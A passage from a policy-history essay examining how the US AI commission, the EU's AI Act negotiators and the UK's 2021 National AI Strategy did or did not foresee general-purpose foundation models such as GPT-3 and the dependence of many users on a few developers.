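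The commission came close to the policy forecast on the cost of computing. In its January draft, it wrote that the most advanced research now required so much data, computing power and engineering that few American researchers could take part. It quoted a 2019 projection that within four years, training the largest model would cost more than launching a rocket into orbit. It warned that the future of AI might "be shaped by a limited group of stakeholders".

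The draft lists five harms from this concentration: professors leave universities for companies, the field becomes less diverse, research follows commercial interests, start-ups have trouble competing, and the gains go to a few regions. All five are about who gets to develop AI, while the policy forecast also concerns everyone who builds on the finished models.

In the draft's introduction, the commission wrote that advanced AI methods were often "prohibitively expensive", but that many tools were public and even non-experts could use them. It meant this as reassurance that AI would not belong only to large states and companies. With foundation models, however, the combination of high development costs and easy use leaves many users dependent on a few developers. The commission was probably thinking of free software that people run themselves, but OpenAI's customers never received a copy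 of GPT-3.

### The national research resource

The commission's main proposal for dealing with the cost of computing was a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students subsidised computing power, datasets and support. The commission first recommended a pilot in early 2020. Congress then ordered a task force to draw up a plan, and in March 2021 the commission proposed a budget.

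| Proposal | Suggested federal money |
|---|---|
| All non-defence AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026, up from about $1 billion in 2020 |
| National AI Research Resource | $30 million a year at first |
| Open knowledge network, a public store of organised facts for AI systems | $25 million a year for five years |
| Scientific datasets at the Department of Energy | $25 million a year for five years |

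These figures come from NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the detailed plan behind the chapter on research. They are a better guide to what the commission expected than its general remarks about the future. It wanted to spend almost as much on organised facts as on computing power for researchers nationwide. That makes sense if progress depends on giving machines knowledge that people have organised. GPT-3, however, had learned its facts from ordinary text, although it got many of them wrong.

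Gwern cites an estimate of $5 million for training GPT-3, so the full $30 million would have paid for about six runs of that size. The commission expected companies to contribute and the budget to grow. It also wanted the resource to use commercial cloud services, to avoid the high initial cost of a government data centre. That was a reasonable way to start quickly, but it would also have sent public money to the kind of company that several commissioners worked for. France had instead bought its own machine, Jean Zay.

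The NAIRR Task Force (2023) published its plan for the resource after ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure National AI Research Resource* puts the request at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is 14 times the commission's opening figure. The resource launched in 2024 as a partnership with companies (Atlantic Council, *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*), four years after the commission first recommended a pilot.

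### Advice that didn't depend on the forecast

The research resource would have been useful whichever kind of AI became dominant, because universities needed computing power to study large language models and would also have needed it to study most of the alternatives. Starting it sooner would have let more people outside the companies examine GPT-3's successors before the public began using them.

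The commission also wanted research on how to predict and control the behaviour of AI systems, and standard ways to measure their risks. It recommended dedicated red teams, groups of experts who would try to break a system and make it "violate rules for appropriate behavior". Developers now test chatbots in much the same way. A government with such a team in 2021 could have used it to test GPT-3 without first deciding whether Gwern or Marcus was right.

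Two other proposals would have helped for similar reasons. One was to hire more technical staff, who could have explained to officials why a fall in loss mattered. The other, from the October 2020 report, was for the Defense Department to coordinate the staff who track new technology. This was narrower than the public "weather forecasting service" that Jack Clark had requested, but it would have given someone the job of noticing the next GPT-3.

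The commission also advised the government to fund areas that companies might neglect. It listed eleven research priorities without mentioning large language models. This omission doesn't count much against the commission, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were already funding such models.

### Global Trends 2040 and the missing consequences

*Global Trends 2040*, a report by the National Intelligence Council, is also dated March 2021. The council, which produces long-range assessments for the US intelligence agencies, expected AI to benefit almost every part of life by 2040, including health care, transport, education and farming. That forecast is too broad to show whether the council expected foundation models. The report also covers population, climate, economics and war over twenty years, so it is a much weaker test of foresight than the commission's report.

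The commission described GPT-3 in October, listed its uses in January and cited the paper again in March, but it did not draw out the consequences. The technical ones would not have taken much imagination to foresee. The commission could have revised its list of limits, added larger language models to its list of frontiers, and asked a red team to test GPT-3 on the work of a few agencies.

The policy consequences were harder to foresee. The commission's mandate was national security and its members were mostly worried about China, so they had little reason to ask what would happen if a tax office and a hospital came to depend on the same American supplier. It would also be unfair to expect them to have predicted a popular chatbot.

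In the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* introducing NSCAI's final report, Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. The remark is a good defence of the commission's wrong guess about hybrid methods, because it had to advise on the next decade, but it doesn't explain why the commission told Congress that machine learning needed large amounts of labelled data and then cited a paper about a model that had learned without that much.

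## General-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, April to November 2021

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), better known as the AI Act, on 21 April 2021, seven weeks after the American commission's report. The American commission only had to give advice, but the European Commission was drafting a law, and a law that leaves out a kind of product still determines who is responsible for it. The Commission drafts EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, must also agree to them.

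The Commission had started work long before GPT-3. It set up a group of 52 experts in 2018 and published a white paper on AI in February 2020. The public consultation on that paper drew 1,215 contributions and closed on 14 June 2020, three days after OpenAI opened its API, so almost no respondents can have tried GPT-3. The Commission had another ten months before publishing the proposal.

### Sorting AI by its intended purpose

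The Commission sorted AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal (Malgieri and Tiani, 2021, *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*).

| Risk | Example | Treatment in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A public authority scoring citizens on their behaviour | Ban |
| High | Software that judges whether someone should get a loan | Checks before sale, including on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy |
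| Limited | A chatbot | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Most other software | No new duties |

A system's risk level depended mainly on its "intended purpose". A Council file from that autumn, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), reprints the definition: the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it.

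Regulating AI according to its use was sensible for most systems in 2021. The same face-matching technique can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and only the second use needs much supervision. EU law already regulated machinery, toys and medical devices in a similar way, so companies and inspectors knew how such rules worked.

If a company sells banks a program for judging loan applicants, the program is high-risk because its brochure names that use, and the company has to check it before selling it. The company could instead rent GPT-3, put twenty old applications and their outcomes in the prompt, and ask for a judgement on the next one. OpenAI never sold GPT-3 as a lending tool. It had offered its models for almost any task in English rather than for a specific context of use, so GPT-3 itself has no clear place on the scale of risk.

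The loan service is still high-risk, so someone has to meet the requirements. But the company that rents the model can't document training data it has never seen, and OpenAI, which could document that data, may not be required to do so.

Other definitions in the proposal had the same problem. The Commission defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose, and a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve that purpose. If a model has no particular purpose, it is hard to say what counts as misuse or good performance. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares the later effort to cover such models to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

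### Chatbots but no language models

The Commission considered software that generates content. Its impact assessment quotes the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system, which covers predictions, recommendations and decisions. The Commission added "content" to that list in the proposal's own definition, so the law would probably have applied to a text generator. The proposal also included a separate rule for chatbots, but it required only that they make clear they were machines.

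Neither the explanation of the proposal's aims nor its 44 definitions mention language models. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) calls AI an "emerging general-purpose technology", but this describes AI as a whole. Its section on the state of the technology does not cover pretraining or models that many products share. The Commission used a diagram from the OECD in which sensors collect data, software chooses an action, and actuators carry it out. This describes a control system such as a thermostat better than a language model such as GPT-3. A footnote adds that most AI systems "are rule-based", meaning that they follow rules written by programmers.

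The footnote may well have been right about the systems in use at the time. The problem, as with the American commission's list of limits, was using a description of current products to plan for later ones. This mattered because the AI Act was going to take years to negotiate and would then have to last.

The Commission knew that, and called its proposal "future-proof". It planned to update its lists of AI techniques and high-risk uses as the technology changed. New high-risk uses had to fall within eight areas named in the law. Updating these lists could not address GPT-3, because its technique was already on the first list and it had no particular use to add to the second.

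### What the Commission heard in August 2021

The Commission took comments on the proposed AI Act until 6 August 2021 and received 304. At least two raised the problem of general-purpose AI, using GPT-3 as an example. Finding out how common this concern was would require checking all 304.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, dated its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) two days before the deadline. According to *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, a reading note on a Utrecht digital-ethics website, the institute argued that a developer who checks a model for one purpose could miss a bias, such as GPT-3's against Muslims, which would then turn up in other products. The institute therefore asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses.

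The example is good, but the remedy is less convincing. If the intended use is nearly any task involving text, nobody can assess every use. The developer would have to test a sample, and the institute's proposal, at least as the note summarises it, didn't explain how to choose one.

Six researchers, most of them at Cambridge, addressed the legal question more directly in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They named GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play several games, as early examples of increasingly general AI. They expected other companies to buy such systems off the shelf and adapt them, for example by fine-tuning a language model to help with legal or medical decisions. They pointed out that the proposal didn't make clear whether the developer or the company adapting the system would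 have to meet the requirements, and that this could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to consider the matter "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

This is very nearly the policy forecast, and the Commission had it in writing almost sixteen months before ChatGPT was released. Clarke and colleagues predicted that many companies would build on models made by others, though not how few developers there would be. The group had already had many discussions with the Commission.

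Their other main request was for adaptable categories. They wanted the Commission to be able to add high-risk uses outside the eight areas, and gave the example of a digital assistant that advises people on money, law or health. People later asked ChatGPT for all three kinds of advice. The researchers also wanted the Commission to be able to expand the information that companies file in a public database, and suggested adding parameter counts and training compute. Both are properties of a model rather than of a use, so rules based on them wouldn't require a model to have an intended purpose.

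The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) made a similar complaint in October in *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?* (2021), a letter to Brando Benifei, who was leading the Parliament's work on the bill. The letter argued that the definition of AI left out systems whose uses are "indeterminate", and gave GPT-3 as an example in a note. The definition covered software that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", and ICCL thought GPT-3 had no such set. This seems doubtful, since people gave GPT-3 the objective of predicting the next word. ICCL made a stronger argument about incentives, warning that a provider could choose the lowest risk category by default. It wanted an outside body to assess such systems before release.

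### Article 52a

Slovenia chaired the Council's negotiations in the second half of 2021. Eighteen of the 27 governments sent it written comments on the first 29 articles. Ireland asked for a definition that would treat AI as "a specific capability of a generic system". Ireland was mainly worried that the law would cover ordinary software, so the request is only weak evidence that it had language models in mind.

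Slovenia described its changes to the other governments on 22 November in a progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021). In paragraph 21, Slovenia announced a new part of the law for AI that people can use for many purposes. It reasoned that if someone builds such AI into another product, the AI's developer may have little or no influence over whether that product complies with the law. Slovenia concluded that whoever gives the AI a purpose and puts it on the market should count as the provider.

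The wording followed a week later in a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It describes general-purpose AI systems as those able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. Article 52a then sets out four rules:

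- Selling or using a general-purpose system does not, by itself, bring that system under the law.
- Anyone who sells or uses it for a purpose that the law covers becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties.
- The same applies to anyone who builds it into a product with such a purpose, whether or not they modify it.
- It makes no difference whether the system is open source.

In the loan example, the company renting GPT-3 would have to meet every requirement, and OpenAI would have to meet none. The preamble says that developers of general-purpose systems "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies using them, but Article 52a doesn't require it.

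Paragraph 21 explains who becomes responsible once a system has a purpose, but it doesn't mention that the original developer is otherwise exempt, so a minister who read only that paragraph could have missed the exemption. The compromise text is much plainer, stating in its summary of changes that general-purpose systems "should not trigger any of the requirements". The Council had restricted both documents to officials, but Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published them on the day the compromise text went out.

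Slovenia's category included systems that were not foundation models. A small, cheap program trained only to turn speech into text would qualify, because many products can use speech recognition. The definition doesn't refer to a model's size, its cost or the number of companies able to build one. The negotiators had noticed that one system could serve many products, but the definition doesn't suggest that they expected a few very expensive systems to serve most of them.

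### For and against the exemption

Malgieri and Tiani reviewed the compromise text within a week. They thought the exemption could give developers more clarity and fewer burdens, but might also leave gaps in protection and weaken developers' duties at the design stage.

The case for applying the high-risk rules to the user of a general-purpose system, rather than its maker, is strongest when the system is simple. The maker of a speech-recognition program can't know whether a customer will use it to dictate shopping lists or to transcribe police interviews. If the maker had to meet the high-risk rules just in case, it would do a lot of paperwork for uses that might never happen. A volunteer who publishes free software would find this even harder. A bank or police force that uses the program knows what it is using it for, can test it on real cases, and can decide not to use it.

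This argument is weaker for GPT-3, because a customer can test how the model handles loan applications but can't inspect its training data or retrain it.

The Future of Life Institute's briefing *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) made the economic case against Article 52a, drawing on a paper by ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. The institute argued that the whole cost of compliance would fall on the developers' customers, many of them small European firms, while the developers were almost all large American or Chinese companies. Some customers might find compliance impossible, and could then lose access to the best models or depend on the developer's goodwill for information while carrying all of the liability. The institute also argued that one check by the developer would cost less than hundreds of checks by its customers.

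GPT-3 already had hundreds of applications in 2021, so the number is plausible. But the saving is probably smaller than the institute suggested, because one check can't replace all the others. A developer could show that its model is secure and rarely produces abuse, but the bank would still have to find out whether it treats loan applicants fairly.

I think the exemption was right to leave testing the loan service to the bank, because only the bank can do it properly. But it should not have excused the developer from describing how it trained the model, since no one else can. A law could have given each company the duty it was able to carry out. The Slovenian presidency seems to have known that the matter wasn't settled, because its progress report lists the division of duties between companies in the supply chain among the issues still to resolve.

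### How the EU reversed the exemption

This part is later knowledge, which nobody negotiating in November 2021 had.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Slovenian compromise | No duties until someone gives it a purpose that the law covers |
| May 2022 | French compromise | Duties if it could serve a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | The Council's agreed position | Duties, with details for the Commission to settle later |
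| June 2023 | The Parliament's position | Separate duties for foundation models |
| August 2025 | The law as adopted | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |

France took over the negotiations in January 2022 and deleted Article 52a in May. The replacement, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), would require any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose to meet several of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy. The developer would also have to give its customers the information they needed to comply.

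The French added a sentence under which any reference to a general-purpose system's intended purpose would mean its "possible use" in high-risk applications. OpenAI would no longer have avoided the requirements just because it had never named loans as an intended purpose.

The French text also had two large exceptions. A developer could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt, although many products could depend on a small firm's model.

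France proposed all this six months before ChatGPT's release, so the product's popularity can't have caused the first reversal. The governments adopted the Council's final position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, which makes it easier to mistake for a response to ChatGPT. That position left the Commission to adapt the duties of general-purpose AI providers through later implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under a law. But Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that this provision was already in earlier drafts by the Czech presidency, which had succeeded the French one.

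ChatGPT had a clearer effect in 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity surprised EU legislators and started a debate about whether general-purpose AI needed its own laws. In April, the AI Now Institute and other researchers, including Timnit Gebru, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, with more than 50 signatories. In June, the Parliament voted for its own version of the law. A later comparison by the Council of the European Union shows that the governments' version had an article on general-purpose AI systems, while the Parliament's had one on foundation models. The Parliament wanted developers to look for problems such as bias early, whatever the model's final use, whereas the French duties had depended on a possible high-risk use.

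The two sides still disagreed about this in October 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note prepared for the negotiations. Gstrein and colleagues call it one of the most controversial subjects in the talks, which ended on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final law defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. A program that only recognises speech would no longer qualify. The duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than three and a half years after Slovenia proposed that there be no such duties.

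### Foresight, judgement and lobbying

National officials met to discuss Article 52a on 30 November 2021, exactly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then they had a name for general-purpose AI, a rough definition, and a rule about who would be responsible for it. The EU's governments therefore knew of the category, even if critics can fairly call the exemption a mistake.

Foresight still mattered, because negotiators who expected a few companies to supply most of the market would have had a better reason to put some duties on those companies. Gstrein and colleagues' remark about surprise concerns ChatGPT's popularity, so it is evidence only that legislators failed to predict adoption. Clarke and colleagues had largely given the Commission the policy forecast in August 2021.

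The Council's documents from November 2021 don't show whether lobbying led to the exemption. Slovenia wrote that it had drawn on the governments' comments and discussions, but it didn't name anyone who had asked for Article 52a. Large developers had the most to gain from the exemption, which is a reason to suspect they wanted it but doesn't show that they got it by lobbying. Campaigners were also lobbying, in the other direction, and the French text of May 2022 gave them part of what they had asked for.

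## The Stanford report and the UK National AI Strategy, August and September 2021

Three months before Slovenia proposed its rule on general-purpose AI, researchers at Stanford University considered calling systems such as GPT-3 "general-purpose models" but chose "foundation models" instead. They thought "general-purpose" conveyed that one model could serve many tasks, but not that the model is unfinished and still needs adapting.

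*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation models" in August 2021. More than 100 people wrote the report, which runs to about 160 pages before the references. It has chapters on training, data, security, medicine, law, education, economics and ethics, so a health ministry official could have started with the one on medicine.

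The report contained little new information about the technology. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that foundation models were technologically "not new", and two of their main examples were already public, BERT for almost three years and GPT-3 for fifteen months. They added a common name for models that people had mostly discussed separately, and explained why these models mattered outside computer science.

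### Why they chose the word "foundation"

Bommasani and colleagues wanted a term that people outside machine learning could use. "Pretrained model" described how developers made the systems but not why they mattered to anyone else. "Language model" was too narrow, because researchers were already using similar methods for images, speech and protein sequences. They chose "foundation model" because a foundation is incomplete by itself, supports many things, and has faults that affect everything built on it.

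Some researchers thought the name "foundation models" oversold the technology. The word "foundation" implies something reliable enough to build on, and Marcus and Davis had shown how unreliable GPT-3 was. Stanford also had an interest in the name catching on, since it had a new Center for Research on Foundation Models.

Bommasani and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They warned that bad foundations are "a recipe for disaster" and admitted that they couldn't tell whether this one was trustworthy. But far more people hear a name than read its caveats, so the critics had a point. The metaphor was still useful to governments, even if the models were poor, because an official who has never heard of a transformer knows why a building inspector checks the foundations before the walls go up.

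### Emergence and homogenization

The report's two central ideas are emergence, where a system's behaviour comes out of its training without anyone designing it, and homogenization, where more and more applications share the same parts. Bommasani and colleagues argued that both had increased with each generation of AI.

| Generation | What emerges from training | What many applications share |
|---|---|---|
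| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to do the task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | Which features of the data matter | The design of the network |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Abilities such as few-shot learning | The trained model itself |

A spam filter illustrates the steps. An early machine-learning filter learned from examples how to weigh the signs of spam, but an expert first had to list those signs, such as capital letters or the word "winner". A deep-learning filter found the signs itself. With a foundation model, the developers of a spam filter, a translation service and a legal search engine all start from a model that has already learned a great deal about text.

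Bommasani and colleagues used "emergence" more broadly than Wei and colleagues, who a year later defined an emergent ability as one that only larger models have. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that nobody had anticipated GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. This is an overstatement, since GPT-2 had already shown traces of that ability.

The evidence for homogenization was stronger. According to the report, developers had made almost all of the best language systems by adapting one of a few models, such as BERT. Google's search engine, which had four billion users, used BERT as one of its signals. This supported the part of the policy forecast about dependence on a few models, because many uses already depended on them. It gave less support to the part about dependence on a few firms. Anyone could download and run BERT, so a company that used it might inherit its flaws but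 didn't need Google's permission or servers. GPT-3's customers needed both from OpenAI.

Suppose that three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject the same good applicant is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 1 in 8,000. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, the chance is 1 in 20. An inspector who checked the lenders one at a time would find a 5% error rate in both cases and would see nothing unusual. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, since they already use similar credit records and a shared model can behave differently after each of them has adapted it.

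*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports a later test of this idea. When systems shared training data, the same people seemed more likely to get bad results from all of them. The paper also argues that sharing is likely because foundation models cost so much that developers have to use each one many times to recover the money.

Bommasani and colleagues were most worried about the combination of emergence and homogenization. Emergence makes it hard to know what a model will do, and homogenization spreads whatever it does across many products. This was a clear argument for giving the models a policy of their own. But they also acknowledged that it is easier to judge the effects of a particular system on particular users than those of a model with unforeseen uses, which is an argument against such a policy.

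The introduction to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gave fairly modest advice. It distinguished research on a model from its deployment, and said developers should put warning labels on research models that weren't fit for use. It said models that affected people's lives needed much stricter testing and auditing. It also noted that companies often deploy foundation models by upgrading an existing product, as Google did with search, so a government that watched only for new products would miss many deployments.

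### What the UK strategy included

Britain published its National AI Strategy on 22 September, about five weeks after the Stanford report. The strategy does not mention GPT-3, large language models or foundation models, either in its text or in the 54 notes to the online edition.

The strategy's closest reference to foundation models is a sentence about the previous decade, which lists "compute-intensive models" and the routine use of "vision, speech, and language modelling" among the advances. This could include GPT-3, but it applies equally well to predictive text on a phone keyboard. Elsewhere the strategy compares AI to James Watt's steam engine. Its everyday examples are spam filters, film recommendations, navigation apps and payment checks, each of which does one job.

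Officials paid much more attention to computing power, which they listed with people, data and finance as a main driver of progress in AI. They recognised a "growing compute gap" between large companies and researchers, linked to OpenAI's "AI and Compute" analysis, and promised a study of what Britain needed. This covers the cost side of the policy forecast. As in the American commission's report, however, the concern was who could develop AI, and the strategy didn't discuss how everyone else would depend on the finished models. It does mention economic activity consolidating onto platforms, but as something common to AI and other digital technology, so officials apparently didn't think AI needed separate treatment on that point.

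AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, was the system with its own box in the strategy. It was a natural choice because DeepMind was based in London, the problem was fifty years old, and the company had released the code and more than 350,000 predictions for free. But as a guide to where AI was going, AlphaFold pointed away from foundation models, because it was built for one scientific problem and DeepMind had given it away.

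The strategy was bolder about the distant future. It said the government took seriously the risk from "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work but might not share their aims. But it also noted that, since the 1950s, researchers had been promising breakthroughs in "about 20 years". The strategy referred to "more general AI" as something to watch. GPT-3 would have been the obvious example, since it already did many tasks, though often badly. But the strategy went from single-task systems to a hypothetical machine that could do almost any task, without discussing the models in between.

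On regulation, the government kept its policy of leaving AI to each sector's regulators for the time being, and promised a white paper (a formal statement of policy) in early 2022. Its main reason, that the risks of AI depend on how it is used, was sensible. Officials also saw that some problems might "fall between the gaps" between regulators. A model that a bank, a clinic and a school all rent is a good example, though officials didn't mention it. Three regulators would each see part of the problem, and none would be responsible for the model.

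### What the drafters could have used

The Stanford report came too late to shape the strategy, because the survey had closed and the pillars were already settled. But the drafters could still add recent news, such as DeepMind's July 2021 release in the AlphaFold box and a consultation that the government had opened "earlier this month". A box on language models would have needed much less agreement between departments than a new policy. GitHub's preview of Copilot, which opened in June, would have made a good example.

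GPT-3 was sixteen months old when the National AI Strategy came out, and the strategy's notes make it less likely that its drafters had never come across the model. For Britain's rank in research citations, the strategy cites Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, which also covered GPT-3. It lists GLUE and SQuAD, two standard tests of language software, among the challenges that had led to breakthroughs. Someone working on the strategy therefore knew that language software was improving fast, or had at least read sources that covered this progress.

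The strategy's failure to name GPT-3 is understandable, because a national strategy is partly an advertisement and GPT-3 was an American product with well-known faults. Whether the strategy named it proves little about what the drafters knew. A more important omission concerns how AI would spread. The National AI Strategy said that AI would spread through the whole economy and that some models needed very expensive computing, but it didn't discuss whether most of the economy might end up using the same few expensive models.

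The British government could have afforded to build a model like GPT-3 and learn from building and using it. The AI Council later cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3. Even the higher figure was less than a twentieth of the £250 million the government had committed to an AI laboratory for the health service. Keeping up with the companies' next models would have been far more expensive, and it isn't obvious that Britain should have tried.

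One promise in the strategy could have made up for the omission. Officials wrote that because AI was developing so fast, the government needed "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI".

### How a government might measure AI

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had just published a plan for doing this, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, which argued that governments should measure AI themselves instead of calling in experts whenever a problem appeared. Jess Whittlestone was one of the Cambridge researchers who wrote to the European Commission that August. Jack Clark had asked Congress for something similar in 2019.

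Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement from monitoring. A government measures AI when it finds out, for example, how often a face-recognition system fails. It monitors AI when it repeats the test often enough to notice a change. They thought that officials should set the goals and keep the data and tools in government, but could pay universities or companies to do some of the work. In-house staff could then also advise other departments.

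| Method | Example from the proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Count research papers by subject | In 2020 computer vision made up 31.7% of AI papers on a large public archive | Mostly free public data |
| Follow scores on standard tests | ImageNet for images, SuperGLUE for language | Someone to choose the tests and interpret the scores |
| Estimate the computing used for new systems | OpenAI's 2018 analysis | Staff who can read technical papers |
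| Test products on sale | The American standards agency NIST tested over 100 face-recognition systems | Suitable datasets and repeated testing |
| Create tests where none exist | Amazon's contests for robots that pick and stow goods | Laboratories and hardware that breaks |

The costs vary widely. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects. The first three methods need little more than people and computers. Ten analysts at an assumed £100,000 each would cost £1 million a year. Robots are expensive to test, and so is any subject that needs a new dataset.

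They also accepted that officials would test only what an ordinary customer could buy, without access to companies' internal work. A government could have tested GPT-3 this way through OpenAI's API, but it would have learned nothing about a model still in training.

Choosing what to measure may be a bigger difficulty than money, because a monitoring team can only notice changes in what it measures. None of the eight pilot projects that Whittlestone and Clark proposed was specifically about language models. They suggested vision systems, industrial robots, harmful incidents, spending on AI and several other subjects. Even Clark, who knew language models well, had not always put them first. One pilot might have found the evidence anyway, because it would have tracked who controlled the talent, data and computing power behind AI. A government that had done this in 2021 would have had good information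 for the policy forecast.

Whittlestone and Clark were too optimistic about scaling laws, which they described as "a high-level indication" of what future systems would be able to do. The laws predict a model's loss, but its specific abilities are much harder to foresee. That difficulty makes regular testing more valuable, because a government that can't predict an ability needs to notice it soon after it appears.

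They also predicted that if governments ignored the proposal, new products would surprise policymakers, who would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The prediction of surprise fits what happened after ChatGPT's release quite well, but the prediction of hurried lawmaking doesn't fit Britain, where ministers responded at first with money and advisers rather than a law.

### What became of the monitoring promise

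The promise was weak from the start. It had no deadline or budget, and it wasn't among the ten actions at the end of the strategy's chapter on governance. Under a firmer, related commitment, the government had six months to set up "horizon scanning functions", meaning staff who look for early signs of change, to increase its awareness of AI safety.

Ministers also used "monitoring" in another sense. Dorries (2021), in *2021 Statement on the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, told Parliament that the government would publish an "execution and monitoring plan" to track whether the strategy was working and how AI affected the economy and society. That information is useful for understanding what AI has already done, but it is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

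In July 2022 the UK government published its first progress report, the AI Action Plan. It lists dozens of actions, including scholarships and a map of England's crops, and promises better figures on the size of the British AI industry. It doesn't mention language models, the horizon-scanning staff or closer monitoring of AI progress. In *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, a law firm's note, Whittaker remarked that it was hard to match the results to the actions in the strategy. The government may have done some of the missing work without reporting it.

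| Promise of September 2021 | Deadline | What had happened by April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Study of Britain's computing needs | March 2022 | A review was under way by July 2022, and the March 2023 budget included about £900 million for computing |
| White paper on regulation | Early 2022 | The government published it in March 2023 |
| Horizon scanning for AI safety | March 2022 | The Action Plan left it out, and the AI Council was again calling for horizon scanning |
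| Closer monitoring of AI progress | None | The Action Plan left it out |

The government knew about language models by then, though. On the same day as the Action Plan, it presented *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) to Parliament. Officials asked how the law should protect people's rights from "large language models trained on content harvested from the web". They explained what made AI hard to regulate with two case studies, a self-driving car and a "Transformer Language Model" that produced text or images. They listed the model's possible problems as leaks of private training data, harmful output and stereotypes.

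The paper appeared in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. The British government, like the EU's negotiators, had therefore described the technology in an official document when few members of the public had used it, but its policy didn't change. The paper proposed that regulators deal with AI according to its use in each sector, because the risks depend mainly on context. The lack of a policy for these models in 2021 might have reflected ignorance or choice, but by July 2022 choice is the better explanation. Officials had still not discussed what would happen if a few companies supplied the models for every sector.

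The AI Council met on 27 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2022), members discussed the new government's priorities, regulation, research funding and progress on the strategy, and agreed to set up a group on skills. The minutes don't mention language models. They are only a summary, but if members had thought the subject urgent, the discussion of priorities for the coming year would have been the time to raise it.

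### From a memo to a £100 million taskforce

Ten weeks to three months later, the AI Council did consider the matter urgent. Its *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a draft memo dated December, warned that Britain was "currently behind" and risked "handing the keys" of an important technology to foreign companies. *AI Council*, a web page about the work of the Council's Cambridge members, describes the text as a letter to the Science Minister.

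The memo called for a "national and sovereign capability" in language models. It predicted their use as personal tutors, assistants to doctors and guides to public services, and warned of disinformation and automated hacking. It recommended that the public sector become an early customer, that the government use its purchases to help British firms grow, and that officials examine the options for a national model.

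The success of ChatGPT, which had just come out, may well have prompted the memo, but the memo's only named example is GPT-3, by then two and a half years old. Its main economic points were that large American and Chinese companies led the investment, academics lacked computing power, and British start-ups had trouble raising long-term money. These points would have been just as valid in September 2021. The Alan Turing Institute already had a programme on foundation models, so some of the preparation had probably begun before the public took an interest.

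Whether Britain was behind depends on whether DeepMind counts as British. The 2021 strategy had treated the company as a national success, and its Chinchilla model had since beaten GPT-3. The memo doesn't mention DeepMind, but it lists its owner, Google, among the large companies investing in the technology. Britain had some of the best people in the field, but a foreign company had controlled their work since Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

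The case for a sovereign model was also incomplete. An intelligence agency has a good reason to want its own model, because it can't easily send its files to an American company's servers, but a tax office that needs help with letters might do just as well with a commercial model and a strong contract. The Council didn't estimate what a national model would cost or how soon it would fall behind the companies' newer models.

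The AI Council's second paper, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (April 2023), was more careful. It drew on consultations in March and adopted Stanford's term. It identified three differences from earlier AI: the models could do a wider range of tasks, people without special skills could use them, and they needed so many resources that a few large companies dominated. The first and third differences together amount to the policy forecast. The second helps explain why the public had taken up ChatGPT so quickly.

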